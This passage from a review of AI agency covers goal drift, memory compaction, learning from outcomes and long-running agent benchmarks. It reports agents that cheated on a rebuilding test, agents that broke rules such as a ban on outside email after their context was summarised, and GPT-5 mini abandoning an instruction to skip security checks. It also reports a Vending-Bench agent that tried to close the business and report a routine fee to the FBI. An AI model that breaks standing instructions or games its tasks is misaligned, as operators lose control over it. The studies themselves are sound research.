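They found a similar pattern in 269 user instructions extracted from 44 real coding sessions. Summaries omitted 6.2 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9 per cent of those about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone. The developer's request not to touch the payments code belongs to the last group, which summaries omitted most often.

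Omitting a rule from a summary does not necessarily lead an agent to break it. In the rebuilding test, the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so forgetting the rules cannot explain why they began. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides more direct evidence on whether compaction leads to breaches. Chen gave seven models rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then made a request that would break the rule. No model broke a rule while the rule was in the full context, but after one compaction, models broke rules in 30 per cent of trials. The summaries had a tight word limit, which probably made the losses worse.

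### Goal drift

An agent can also abandon a goal that is still in its instructions. Researchers call a gradual departure from an assigned goal "goal drift". Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it with a simulated investment fund. The agent's standing instructions were either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, it received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal but did not order it to switch.

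The main drift score is φ_b − φ_e, where φ_b is the share of the available money that the agent invests in line with its goal when nobody pressures it, and φ_e is the same share under test. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2. If it rises, the score is zero.

With simply worded instructions, the four models tested scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was lower emissions. Telling the agent that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly.

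In a harder version, the agent was instructed to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Agents were worse at selling the old investments than at choosing new ones.

Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents drifted because their instructions were too far back in the text. Meaningless filler of the same length caused much less drift than the real history. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that the models were imitating the pattern of their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

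Newer models drift less on the basic test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated it with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. They found essentially no drift over 30 steps in any model except the older GPT-4o mini.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) reports a less reassuring result. Coding agents did twelve programming tasks in a row with a standing instruction to favour one value over another, while the code contained comments favouring the other value. When GPT-5 mini was told to prefer speed over an extra security check, it was breaking the instruction in every run by the ninth task. It showed no comparable drift when the instruction favoured security.

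The instruction stayed in the agent's context throughout, so memory loss is an unlikely explanation. The agent reopened a question that the instruction had settled, which Bratman says an intention should normally prevent. It may have had a good reason, since a careful engineer might also object to skipping a security check. But the engineer would normally raise the objection with whoever gave the instruction before departing from it.

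### Does the model have a state of its own?

If an agent's memory consists of text that a harness supplies, the model arguably has no state of its own. Each call begins with the same weights, and anything specific to the user or the task arrives as text that the harness or its operator can edit or remove. Unlike a person, who can read a note, lose it and still act on it, a model can act on a note only while the text is in its context window. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) denies that language models are autonomous agents on the related ground that a model's activity neither produces the model nor even directly affects it.

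One reply is that the agent is more than the model. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, define the agent as the model together with its harness, which provides the memory. *The Horizon Gap* instead uses "agent" for the model and its prompting, and treats the harness as separate. Choosing between these definitions does not show which part is responsible for what the agent does later.

Still, a system can have a state that its central component lacks. To fix the number game, Kocakir and Ugurdag propose having ordinary software draw the number, store it where the model cannot read it, and score each guess. The model only announces the scores, so the secret number is part of the system's state but not the model's.

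Swapping out the model or the files is a more informative test of where the state is kept. If it is in the files, a new model given those files should behave as the old one did. If it is in the model, the old model should behave the same way with a new set of files.

Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini run the investment fund for 30 steps and drift from its goal, then had other models continue from its record. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift, although they had not drifted when they started from the beginning. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the original goal despite inheriting the same record.

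Chen used three models and tested every combination of summary writer and acting model. Each combination had 15 trials, and the table shows the percentage in which the acting model broke the rule.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

The results show that both the summariser and the acting model affect how often the rule is broken, although Chen concludes that only the summariser does. GLM broke the rule in 7 per cent of trials with its own summaries and 53 per cent with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek broke the rule almost three times as often as Claude when both used DeepSeek's summaries.

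The same model can behave differently when its record changes. Chen also gave GLM a summary without the rule, and GLM broke the rule in 60 per cent of trials. With the rule restored, GLM broke it in none. Shkolnikov's models likewise followed whichever secret choice was in their context.

In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) removed an agent's external store of plans while the agent played a simple computer game. The rate at which it abandoned its plan rose from 0 to 100 per cent. The score compared the agent with a plan that the software no longer showed it, which makes the rise less striking. The 100 per cent figure also comes from two usable runs, and no version of the agent completed a level. Still, the result confirms that the plan was in the store and that the model did not reconstruct it.

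In another test, Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the instructions to favour lower emissions and had the same model continue with its history intact. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched goals. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, so the record of their past actions influenced them more than the current instructions did.

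These swaps support the view that the model has no lasting state apart from its weights, and they support treating the model and harness together as a system that does have one. Facts move with the files, but a commitment also depends on the model, because the harness has to preserve the text and the text has to constrain what the model does.

Evidence of an agent's progress can lie outside the agent. A coding agent, for example, can tell from the edited program how much of the work is done. Xu and colleagues count such files as part of the workspace, not the agent. By that standard, some of what lets a coding agent resume its work is not internal state.

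The division also matters when a company replaces the model behind a personal assistant and keeps the user's files. The new model can read about the peanut allergy as easily as the old one. But if the user has told the assistant never to contact their employer, the company would need to test whether the new model still follows that instruction.

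## Changing behaviour in response to outcomes

Outcome revision requires that the results of an agent's earlier actions change how it acts later. Keeping a full record of its work is not enough, because the agent can still make the same mistake every day.

The thermostat is a hard case. The results of its own heating affect what it does next, but it always responds to a given reading in the same way. If its owner fits a weaker heater, it doesn't learn to switch on earlier. The idea of changing behaviour in response to outcomes is only useful if it means a change in how a system responds to the same situation. A thermostat that recorded how long the room took to warm up and adjusted its starting time would barely meet that standard.

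### Four depths of revision

The shallowest kind of revision corrects a single step without changing the plan. For example, a coding agent renames a function, runs the tests, finds that another file still uses the old name, and fixes that file. Any agent that runs in a loop like Codex's can do this.

A system revises its behaviour more deeply when it changes its plan. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an AI model playing an unfamiliar maze game. The model first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols, and compared its predictions with what it observed. The best current systems can revise their plans this way, at least in games with fixed rules.

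An agent can also change the procedures it will use in later tasks. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes an experiment in which models saw how the software through which they act had performed, then rewrote it. The changes that present systems make often fail to help with new tasks.

The deepest revision changes an agent's goals. Chai and Railton (2025) observe in *Agency in Humans and AI* that people still specify most AI systems' goals and leave the systems to form subgoals and plans, whereas humans and other natural agents also modify their end goals. An AI assistant whose user wants the cheapest electricity would do this if it switched supplier four times in a year, saw how much trouble the switching caused, and stopped pursuing the lowest price.

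Even this example is doubtful, because the assistant's goal may always have been to serve its user, and it may only have dropped a poor way of doing so. An agent needs some standard to judge that a goal has turned out badly, and that standard can look like a deeper goal. The same problem arises for people. A lawyer who becomes a teacher may have changed goals, or may have found a new way to pursue the same goal of a satisfying life.

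No current system clearly reaches this depth. The agents on Cloos and colleagues' island chose their own projects, but they moved on because a project was finished, which is different from giving up a goal because of what pursuing it led to. Self-modifying systems do not reach it either because, as Shkolnikov points out, someone else supplies the score that determines which of their changes are kept.

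### Why agency might require adaptation

In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) make adaptation one of three conditions for what they call functional agency. The system must generate actions directed at an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes to maintain or improve its performance. They argue that a system could not stay goal-directed over time without adapting. For example, if one finger of a robot hand weakens and the hand keeps closing it with the old force, the hand will start dropping things, however good its original settings were.

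The thermostat generates actions but fails the other two conditions. Its designers understood how heating affects a room, but the thermostat itself has no representation of this. Miehling and colleagues do not require a system to choose its own goals, so a task-bound coding agent can have functional agency.

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a different reason for requiring learning. He held that action is behaviour governed by thought, and he wanted to explain how the content of a thought could affect what a body does. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains Dretske's answer with the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. Pecking in that state brings palatable food, so the bird learns to peck whenever the state occurs. The state now causes pecking partly because it indicates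 red pellets, and for Dretske this makes it something like a belief that red pellets are there.

A thermostat also has an internal state that indicates cold and causes heating, but its designers built in that connection. Dretske's other example is the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Some state inside the plant must track the season, but the plant did not learn to respond to it.

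Daniel Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning has to establish the connection when evolution or design could do so. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) similarly suggests that designers could load a machine in advance with states "destined" to acquire their meaning later. Butlin mentions the reply that an agent should have some independence from what its designers knew, but accepts that the learning requirement needs more defence.

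Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to assign pictures to 1,000 categories. Pictures of pandas produce a particular pattern of activity inside it, and training preserved the link between that pattern and the answer "panda" because the pattern tracks pandas. AlexNet therefore meets the conditions, but it pursues no goal, since its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

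Butlin therefore requires learning that is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that the system learns to produce an output because of what the output makes possible later. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, has this feature. In a common version called Q-learning, the system keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After acting, it moves that estimate in the direction of the error

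*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the immediate reward, γ is a discount on later rewards, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. Suppose a robot opens a door. This earns nothing, but the best action on the other side has an estimated value of 10. If γ is 0.9 and the robot values opening the door at 4, the error is 0 + 9 − 4 = 5, so the estimate goes up. The robot comes to open the door because of what lies behind it.

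On this view, a language model that has only learned to predict the next word is not an agent, because its predictions during training do not affect the text it sees next. Many of today's models have had further training. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes reward training in which a model takes many steps in a software environment and the outcome of the whole episode determines the reward. A model trained this way has a much better claim to agency by Butlin's standard. Butlin's later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), argues that reinforcement learners that use a model of their environment to look ahead can even act for reasons.

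Under these learning requirements, neither Dretske nor Butlin would count the bacterium as an agent if it inherits all its responses and never learns, although many biologists and philosophers do. The bacterium keeps itself alive but revises its own behaviour in response to outcomes only a little, if at all. A game-playing program can revise its behaviour extensively without maintaining itself.

### The outcome-devaluation test

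A system can learn that an action produces a reward but fail to adjust when the reward is no longer worth having. Psychologists use outcome devaluation to test whether an animal is acting for a particular result or from habit.

In a version described in *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility*, rats first learn that one lever produces food pellets and another a sucrose solution. The experimenters then give a rat free access to one reward for an hour so that it has its fill. Next, they put the rat in a chamber with both levers for ten minutes and deliver no rewards. They calculate an index, (*V* − *D*)/(*V* + *D*), where *V* is the number of presses on the lever for the reward that is still valuable and *D* is the number on the other lever. A rat that presses 30 times on the first and 10 on the second scores 0.5, while one that ignores the change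 in value scores about zero.

Rats often perform an action less once its reward has lost its value. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, all three groups did so, whether or not they had received cocaine. But according to *Navigation through the complex world* (2023), extensively trained animals often keep performing the action, which suggests that practice has turned it into a habit.

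Withholding the reward during the test is essential. *Stimulus control of habits* reports on rats that had learned to avoid sucrose pellets after injections of lithium chloride, which made them ill. These rats pressed a lever as much as untreated rats when presses produced nothing, but they pressed less once presses produced pellets again. If the experimenters had run only the rewarded test, they could have mistaken this response to new experience for evidence that the rats were already using what they had learned about the pellets.

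Schulz and Scheuber suggest two ways to run the test on an AI agent. The experimenter can silently set the reward to zero or tell the agent that the reward is now worthless. The silent version resembles the rewarded test with rats, because the agent can see that its actions no longer earn a reward, so the test measures new learning. Telling the agent avoids this problem, but a language model might stop only because the announcement reads like an instruction to stop.

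A closer match to the rat experiment would let the agent discover the change while doing something else. Suppose a shopping assistant has learned over many orders that buying from either of two shops earns its user loyalty points. While checking an unrelated bill, it finds that one shop's points are now worthless. The experimenter then gives it another order without showing it any information about points. If it chooses the shop whose points still have value, it has combined what it knew about the action with what it later learned about the result.

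A failure would be harder to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect limited ability instead of a lack of goals. The experimenter should therefore also ask the assistant which points still have value. If it answers correctly but keeps using the wrong shop, habit becomes a better explanation. The agents that carried on after researchers replaced their task with "xxxx" behaved similarly, although that experiment removed the goal without changing the outcome's value.

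*Predictive representations* (2024) points out that an animal could pass without a model of the steps between an action and its outcome, by storing a prediction of where each action leads. Such an animal would respond correctly when the food lost its value, but could go wrong if an intermediate step started leading somewhere else.

### Learning in context, in notes and in weights

Suppose a coding agent finds that a project's tests fail unless a database is running. It can use this lesson while the failed test is in its context window, and in later sessions if it saves a note. The model's developer could also train the model on many such episodes, which would change its weights and affect its behaviour in every project.

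Schulz and Scheuber tell these cases apart with a "fresh start", a new conversation with nothing carried over, not even saved notes. This removes anything the agent learned only from its context or notes but leaves what is in its weights. If the lesson returns when the experimenter restores the notes, it was stored in the notes.

Lessons kept in context or in notes take effect without training, and a user can read or delete the notes. Changes to the weights work without stored text, but they are hard to inspect and can have unwanted effects on later learning. Schulz and Scheuber cite a study by Nikishin and colleagues in which agents that overfitted to their early experience became worse at learning the rest of their task.

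Miehling and colleagues put language models in the contextual category because they adjust to a conversation without changing their parameters. In their table, humans can also reflect on how they learn and change strategy altogether. This classification was fair for a bare model in 2025, but it fits an agent with a harness less well. An agent that rewrites its own instructions can change its strategy for months without any change to its weights.

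### ARC-AGI-3

The best-known test of learning through interaction is *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). It consists of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on cells, but receives no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Humans with no special training can solve every game.

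The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level it is

min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²,

where *h* is a human baseline and *a* is the AI's number of actions. An AI that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1 per cent for that level. Blind trial and error therefore earns very little, even if it eventually succeeds.

At the release in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50 per cent, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 0.20 and xAI's Grok 4.20 at 0.10. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72.

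Part of this rise comes from a change in how ARC Prize runs the test. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and summarises long histories, using features the model's developer designed. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness in September and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. GPT-6.2's perfect score also came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3 per cent for GPT-6.2 with the standard setup.

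OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) helps explain why the setup matters so much. The official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the model scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, up from 13.3 per cent, and wrote about a sixth as much text.

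The model had the same weights in both setups but differed in how much of its experience it could still use, so the lower score is not a good measure of how well the model learns. Memory is not the only factor, since newer models also do far better with the minimal interface. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels.

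ARC Prize acknowledges that the games are deterministic and have closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world. The benchmark also tests learning within a single game, so a model could master every game without using anything it learned in one to play the next.

### Carrying lessons into later tasks

Lehmann and Vahdati used the same games to test whether lessons carry over. Each model wrote its own harness, played five games with it, and received the source code, scores, costs and records of play. It could then rewrite any part of the harness, and it went through this process twice without human guidance. The model's weights never changed. The researchers also ran every version on 20 other games that gave the model no feedback, for a total of 27 runs across nine combinations of model and effort setting.

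After two revisions, scores had risen by an average of 8.42 points on the five practice games but only 2.80 points on the 20 unseen games. The 95 per cent interval for the gain on unseen games runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so there may have been no average benefit. Fifteen harnesses improved on those games and 12 got worse. The 5.62-point gap between the two gains suggests that the models often learned something about the practice games that did not apply elsewhere.

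The models were free to leave a harness as it was, but they changed it every time. When Lehmann and Vahdati went back and picked the version that had done best on the practice games, the average gain on the other games rose to 4.53 points. Much of the models' shortfall came from poor judgement about when to keep a harness that already worked. Better harnesses were possible, since human-guided ones had reached 100 on the public games with some recent models.

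Lehmann and Vahdati cite SEAGym, in which an agent completed 39 of 40 updates to its harness while its success on test tasks fell by 14.5 percentage points. They also cite RRSI, which achieved gains on new tasks over 20 to 40 rounds by restricting which changes the system could propose and accept. These results don't come from long trials with real users, but they give reason to doubt that an assistant will get better merely because it keeps updating itself.

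Some researchers think the best agents should never stop learning. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise. It treats an agent as a function from its history of actions and observations to probabilities for its next action. It then defines a basis as a chosen set of simpler agents, such as all the possible settings of a particular neural network. Any agent whose behaviour amounts to switching among members of the basis can be seen as searching through it. An agent that never settles permanently on the behaviour of one member is a continual learning agent relative to that basis. A problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if all the best agents for it are of this kind.

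Their example is a grid world with ten possible sets of rules and rewards. At every step, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching to a different set, and the agent can't see which one is in force. One Q-learning agent adjusted its estimates by the same proportion throughout, while another made smaller and smaller adjustments until it stopped learning. The first agent earned more reward, because any fixed strategy goes out of date when the world switches.

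Whether an agent has stopped searching depends on the choice of basis. An assistant with frozen weights has stopped if the basis is the set of possible weight settings, but if the basis is a set of fixed ways of handling a request, it may keep switching among them as its notes accumulate. Abel and colleagues reply that practical limits on computing power and design usually make some bases more sensible than others.

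Their definition also includes agents that don't change their behaviour in response to outcomes. A program that used one fixed strategy on odd days and another on even days would count as a continual learning agent relative to those two strategies, because it would never settle on either. Yet its results would have no effect on which strategy it used.

### Whose learning is it?

Most of what a deployed language model can do comes from training that ended before anyone used it. *Discovering Agents* generally denies agency to a system whose settings no longer change and attributes agency to the training process instead. Butlin, by contrast, holds that an action is an output with the right kind of causal history, so a system that learned through reinforcement remains an agent after its developers freeze it. If a coding agent runs the tests before reporting back because doing so led to reward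 in training, that history still explains why it runs them.

This seems to explain correctly why the agent acts as it does, but it has a strange consequence. Butlin accepts that a second model trained to imitate the agent's choices in every situation would not be an agent, even if nobody could tell the two apart by their behaviour.

Learning in training less plausibly counts as the deployed system changing its own behaviour in response to outcomes. One training run can supply the weights for thousands of assistants, and none of them took the actions that earned the rewards. Shkolnikov's simulated dish is a simple parallel. When he reversed the left and right food sensors, a frozen controller kept steering away from the food. A population that was still changing came to steer differently, but this happened because mutated copies replaced existing controllers, not because any single controller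 learned.

The same assistant can still revise its behaviour after deployment. For example, it might order from a restaurant that delivers an hour late, note the delay, and choose another restaurant next time. The result of its own action has then changed what it does. Its ability to learn came from training, much as a person's ability to learn comes partly from evolution. But the assistant itself learned the lesson about the restaurant, provided that the harness that stores the note counts as part of the assistant.

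## Long tasks and long-lived operation

An assistant that learns on Monday to avoid a slow restaurant can use the lesson on Thursday only if it is still running. Some agents now keep working for days. This does not necessarily make them less task-bound, because a system can work for a very long time on a single task and then stop.

### Ten days on one task

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spent ten days reproducing a published result in reinforcement learning. The result was that training collapses when a model learns from records that are too out of date, but a particular correction keeps it stable. The agent had to show both effects at two model sizes, and a person checked in once a day.

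The task was much longer than the agent's context window, the life of a single software process, the gap between the person's visits, and the time before some component failed. The harness therefore kept everything important in files. Each time a clock started a fresh session of the main model, the session read the files, decided what to do, handed most of the work to other sessions, and wrote the new state back before it exited. Over the ten days, the main model woke 211 times and went through 47 context resets. It ran about 40 experiments and eventually reproduced the result. Along the way it referred 25 questions upwards, including nine decisions that only the person could make.

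This agent was task-bound throughout. The person supplied the objective, which determined which experiments were worth running and when the work was finished.

The agent did maintain its own way of working. A worker session that was supposed to watch a training job ended before the job did, which left the hardware idle. The agent then included a rule against this in its instructions to later workers. When it happened again, the rule became a guard in the harness that stopped a worker from quitting early, and the problem did not recur. But these improvements served the one assigned result. Nijkamp and colleagues call the campaign an existence proof, and a single run cannot show how often such a system would succeed.

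### Episodic and lifecycle tasks

Dou and colleagues distinguish a long-horizon task from a long-lived setting. A long-horizon task involves extended work toward one objective and ends when that objective is resolved. A long-lived setting spans many objectives and consists of the users, files, rules, decisions and procedures whose effects outlast individual tasks. An accountant who spends three months on one audit has a long-horizon task. An accountant who keeps a shop's books for ten years works in a long-lived setting, even if no job takes more than an afternoon, because each job depends on how earlier ones were done.

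Dou and colleagues describe two kinds of task within a long-lived setting. An episodic task produces a particular result for a user, while a lifecycle task maintains or improves conditions that future tasks will share. Both are bounded, and the same model, memory and tools can carry out either kind.

The main example is an agent that files expense reports through a website. When the website's layout changes, the agent's submissions start to fail. One failure might be an accident, but repeated failures after the change suggest that the stored procedure is out of date. The agent then takes on a lifecycle task, in which it inspects the new layout, revises the procedure and submits a test report. A successful test report completes the task, but a separate review decides whether the agent should adopt the new procedure. The review first replays the procedure on the types of report that used to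 work, and the agent keeps the old version in case the new one fails.

It doesn't matter who starts the task. Dou and colleagues classify tasks by their purpose and by what counts as completing them, so either kind can come from the user or from the agent:

| | Episodic task | Lifecycle task |
|---|---|---|
| **The user starts it** | Prepare this month's sales report | Use this format for all future reports |
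| **The agent starts it** | Draft an invoice that the user forgot to send | Revise a procedure that keeps failing |

A single request can call for both episodic work and maintenance. "Prepare the report, and use the same layout from now on" asks for a report and a lasting change. An assistant can therefore do a good deal of maintenance without ever acting unprompted, and one that does act unprompted may do no maintenance at all.

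Purpose can be hard to determine, however. Suppose a coding agent repairs an unreliable test that has been delaying every change to a project. The repair looks like an episodic task with a clear result if a developer asked for it, but like a lifecycle task if the agent did it to make its own later work go smoothly, even though the edited code could be identical. The completion condition helps only if somebody has stated one, and a developer who says "fix this test" usually hasn't said whether one passing run is enough.

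A system can run for a long time without having a long task. A thermostat may run for twenty years, but keeping a room warm has no point of completion, so it is not a long-horizon task. The thermostat also doesn't manage a series of objectives, unless each new set point counts as one. Nor is long operation a sign of self-maintenance, since a thermostat doesn't maintain itself, while a bacterium that may divide within half an hour in good conditions does.

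### Episodes and continuing problems

Reinforcement learning formalizes part of this distinction. An episodic problem consists of separate attempts, each with a final state, such as the end of a chess game. A continuing problem, such as regulating a chemical plant, has no final state. *The Horizon Gap* applies the idea of episodes to language-model agents and defines an episode as one complete attempt at a task, ending in success, failure or a time-out.

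A continuing problem has no last reward, so the simple sum of rewards can grow without limit. A common solution is to discount later rewards, as in the Q-learning example of the robot and the door. The agent then tries to maximise

*G* = *R*₁ + γ*R*₂ + γ²*R*₃ + …,

where *R*₁ is the next reward and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If every reward is 1, the sum comes to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps. Rewards beyond that point still count, but the first 100 steps carry about 63 per cent of the total weight.

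The effective horizon is how far ahead consequences matter to the agent's choices, and it does not depend on how long the agent runs. A controller with γ = 0 considers only the next reward, even if it operates for decades. In clock time, the horizon also depends on the length of a step. At one decision a minute, γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 minutes, and a 30-day horizon would require γ to be about 0.99998.

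Facing a continuing problem also does not make a system an agent in the large. The plant controller faces one, but it may follow a fixed rule and never check whether its procedures still work. The formal distinction depends on whether the problem ends, while Dou and colleagues are concerned with what the agent keeps track of between tasks.

### How METR measures long tasks

The best-known measurements of long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI agent is predicted to complete half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled human two hours.

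METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, then takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It runs the AI agent on each task six times and checks for cheating. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* adds that this is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time. Such a curve has the form

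*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half.

Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and found faster recent growth, with the horizon doubling every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024.

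By early 2026 the best models could do most of these tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November, after adding much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

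### What the time horizon leaves out

METR says that an agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not the time the AI spends on them, so a horizon of a week does not mean that an agent works unattended for a week. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

METR also requires a task to be a coherent unit that nobody could easily split up. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By this standard, handling a thousand short requests over a year does not show that an assistant has a long time horizon. A model with a time horizon of a week also has not shown that it can look after someone's affairs for a year.

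The trend in METR's time horizons is better established than any single model's horizon. In the version with 228 tasks, METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

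There is more dispute about how far the results apply to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can check whether an attempt succeeded. The people it times have little background on the project, so their speed resembles a new contractor's more than an experienced employee's. In its November update, METR tried to include work that requires more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

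Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticises horizons extrapolated from METR's trend by comparing them with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal research work. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizon for the best models on 1 September was 26.7 hours. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes.

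Some of that gap comes from the method. Naam inferred these models' time horizons from their scores on a general index of capabilities rather than using METR's own measurements. The internal tasks may also include some that nobody could complete, an objection he discusses. But these problems can't easily explain all of a gap of more than a hundredfold, and the gap fits METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier tasks. A time horizon is best read as describing performance on well-specified technical work.

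### A year with a vending machine

Simulated businesses come closer to long-lived operation. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, Andon Labs, 2025) puts language-model agents in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the cash. Each step is easy, but a full run can take more than 20 million tokens, so the agent has to keep managing the business coherently long after its early messages have left the context window.

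Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of about $2,200, while the one human tested reached $844. But every model had runs that went badly wrong. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistakenly treated its orders as delivered, failed to restock, and decided to close the business, which the simulation did not allow. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, the agent tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when these breakdowns happened and when the context window filled up, so lack of memory space is probably not the main cause.

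Later models earn much more. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and scores models by their final bank balance. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about $5,000, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026.

It is unclear whether these agents have a long-horizon task or operate in a long-lived setting. Their suppliers, prices and stock persist across hundreds of small jobs, which suggests a long-lived setting. But if the objective is to have as much money as possible on day 365, the whole year is one task.

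One way to tell is to look at the last few days. An agent that is trying to maximise its final balance should stop ordering stock that it can't sell in time. An agent that is trying to keep a business going should reorder as usual, because there will be customers next week. An experimenter could tell one group of agents that the business ends on day 365 and another that it will continue, then compare their orders. If the orders don't differ, the agents are probably following a routine that doesn't depend on how long the business will last.

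### Failure and repair

Suppose an agent has a constant chance of failing in each hour of operation, however long it has already run. If it has a 50 per cent chance of getting through 10 hours without a failure, its chance of getting through *t* hours is

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/10).

The 10 hours here are running time, whereas METR's horizon is measured in human working time. The chance of success is 80 per cent at about 3.2 hours and 25 per cent at 20 hours. Without repair, the agent will almost certainly fail long before 30 days (720 hours), when the chance of success is 2^(−72), or about one in 5 × 10^21.

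Better reliability alone is a slow way to fix this. The agent would need a failure rate 72 times lower to have even a 50 per cent chance of running for 30 days without a failure.

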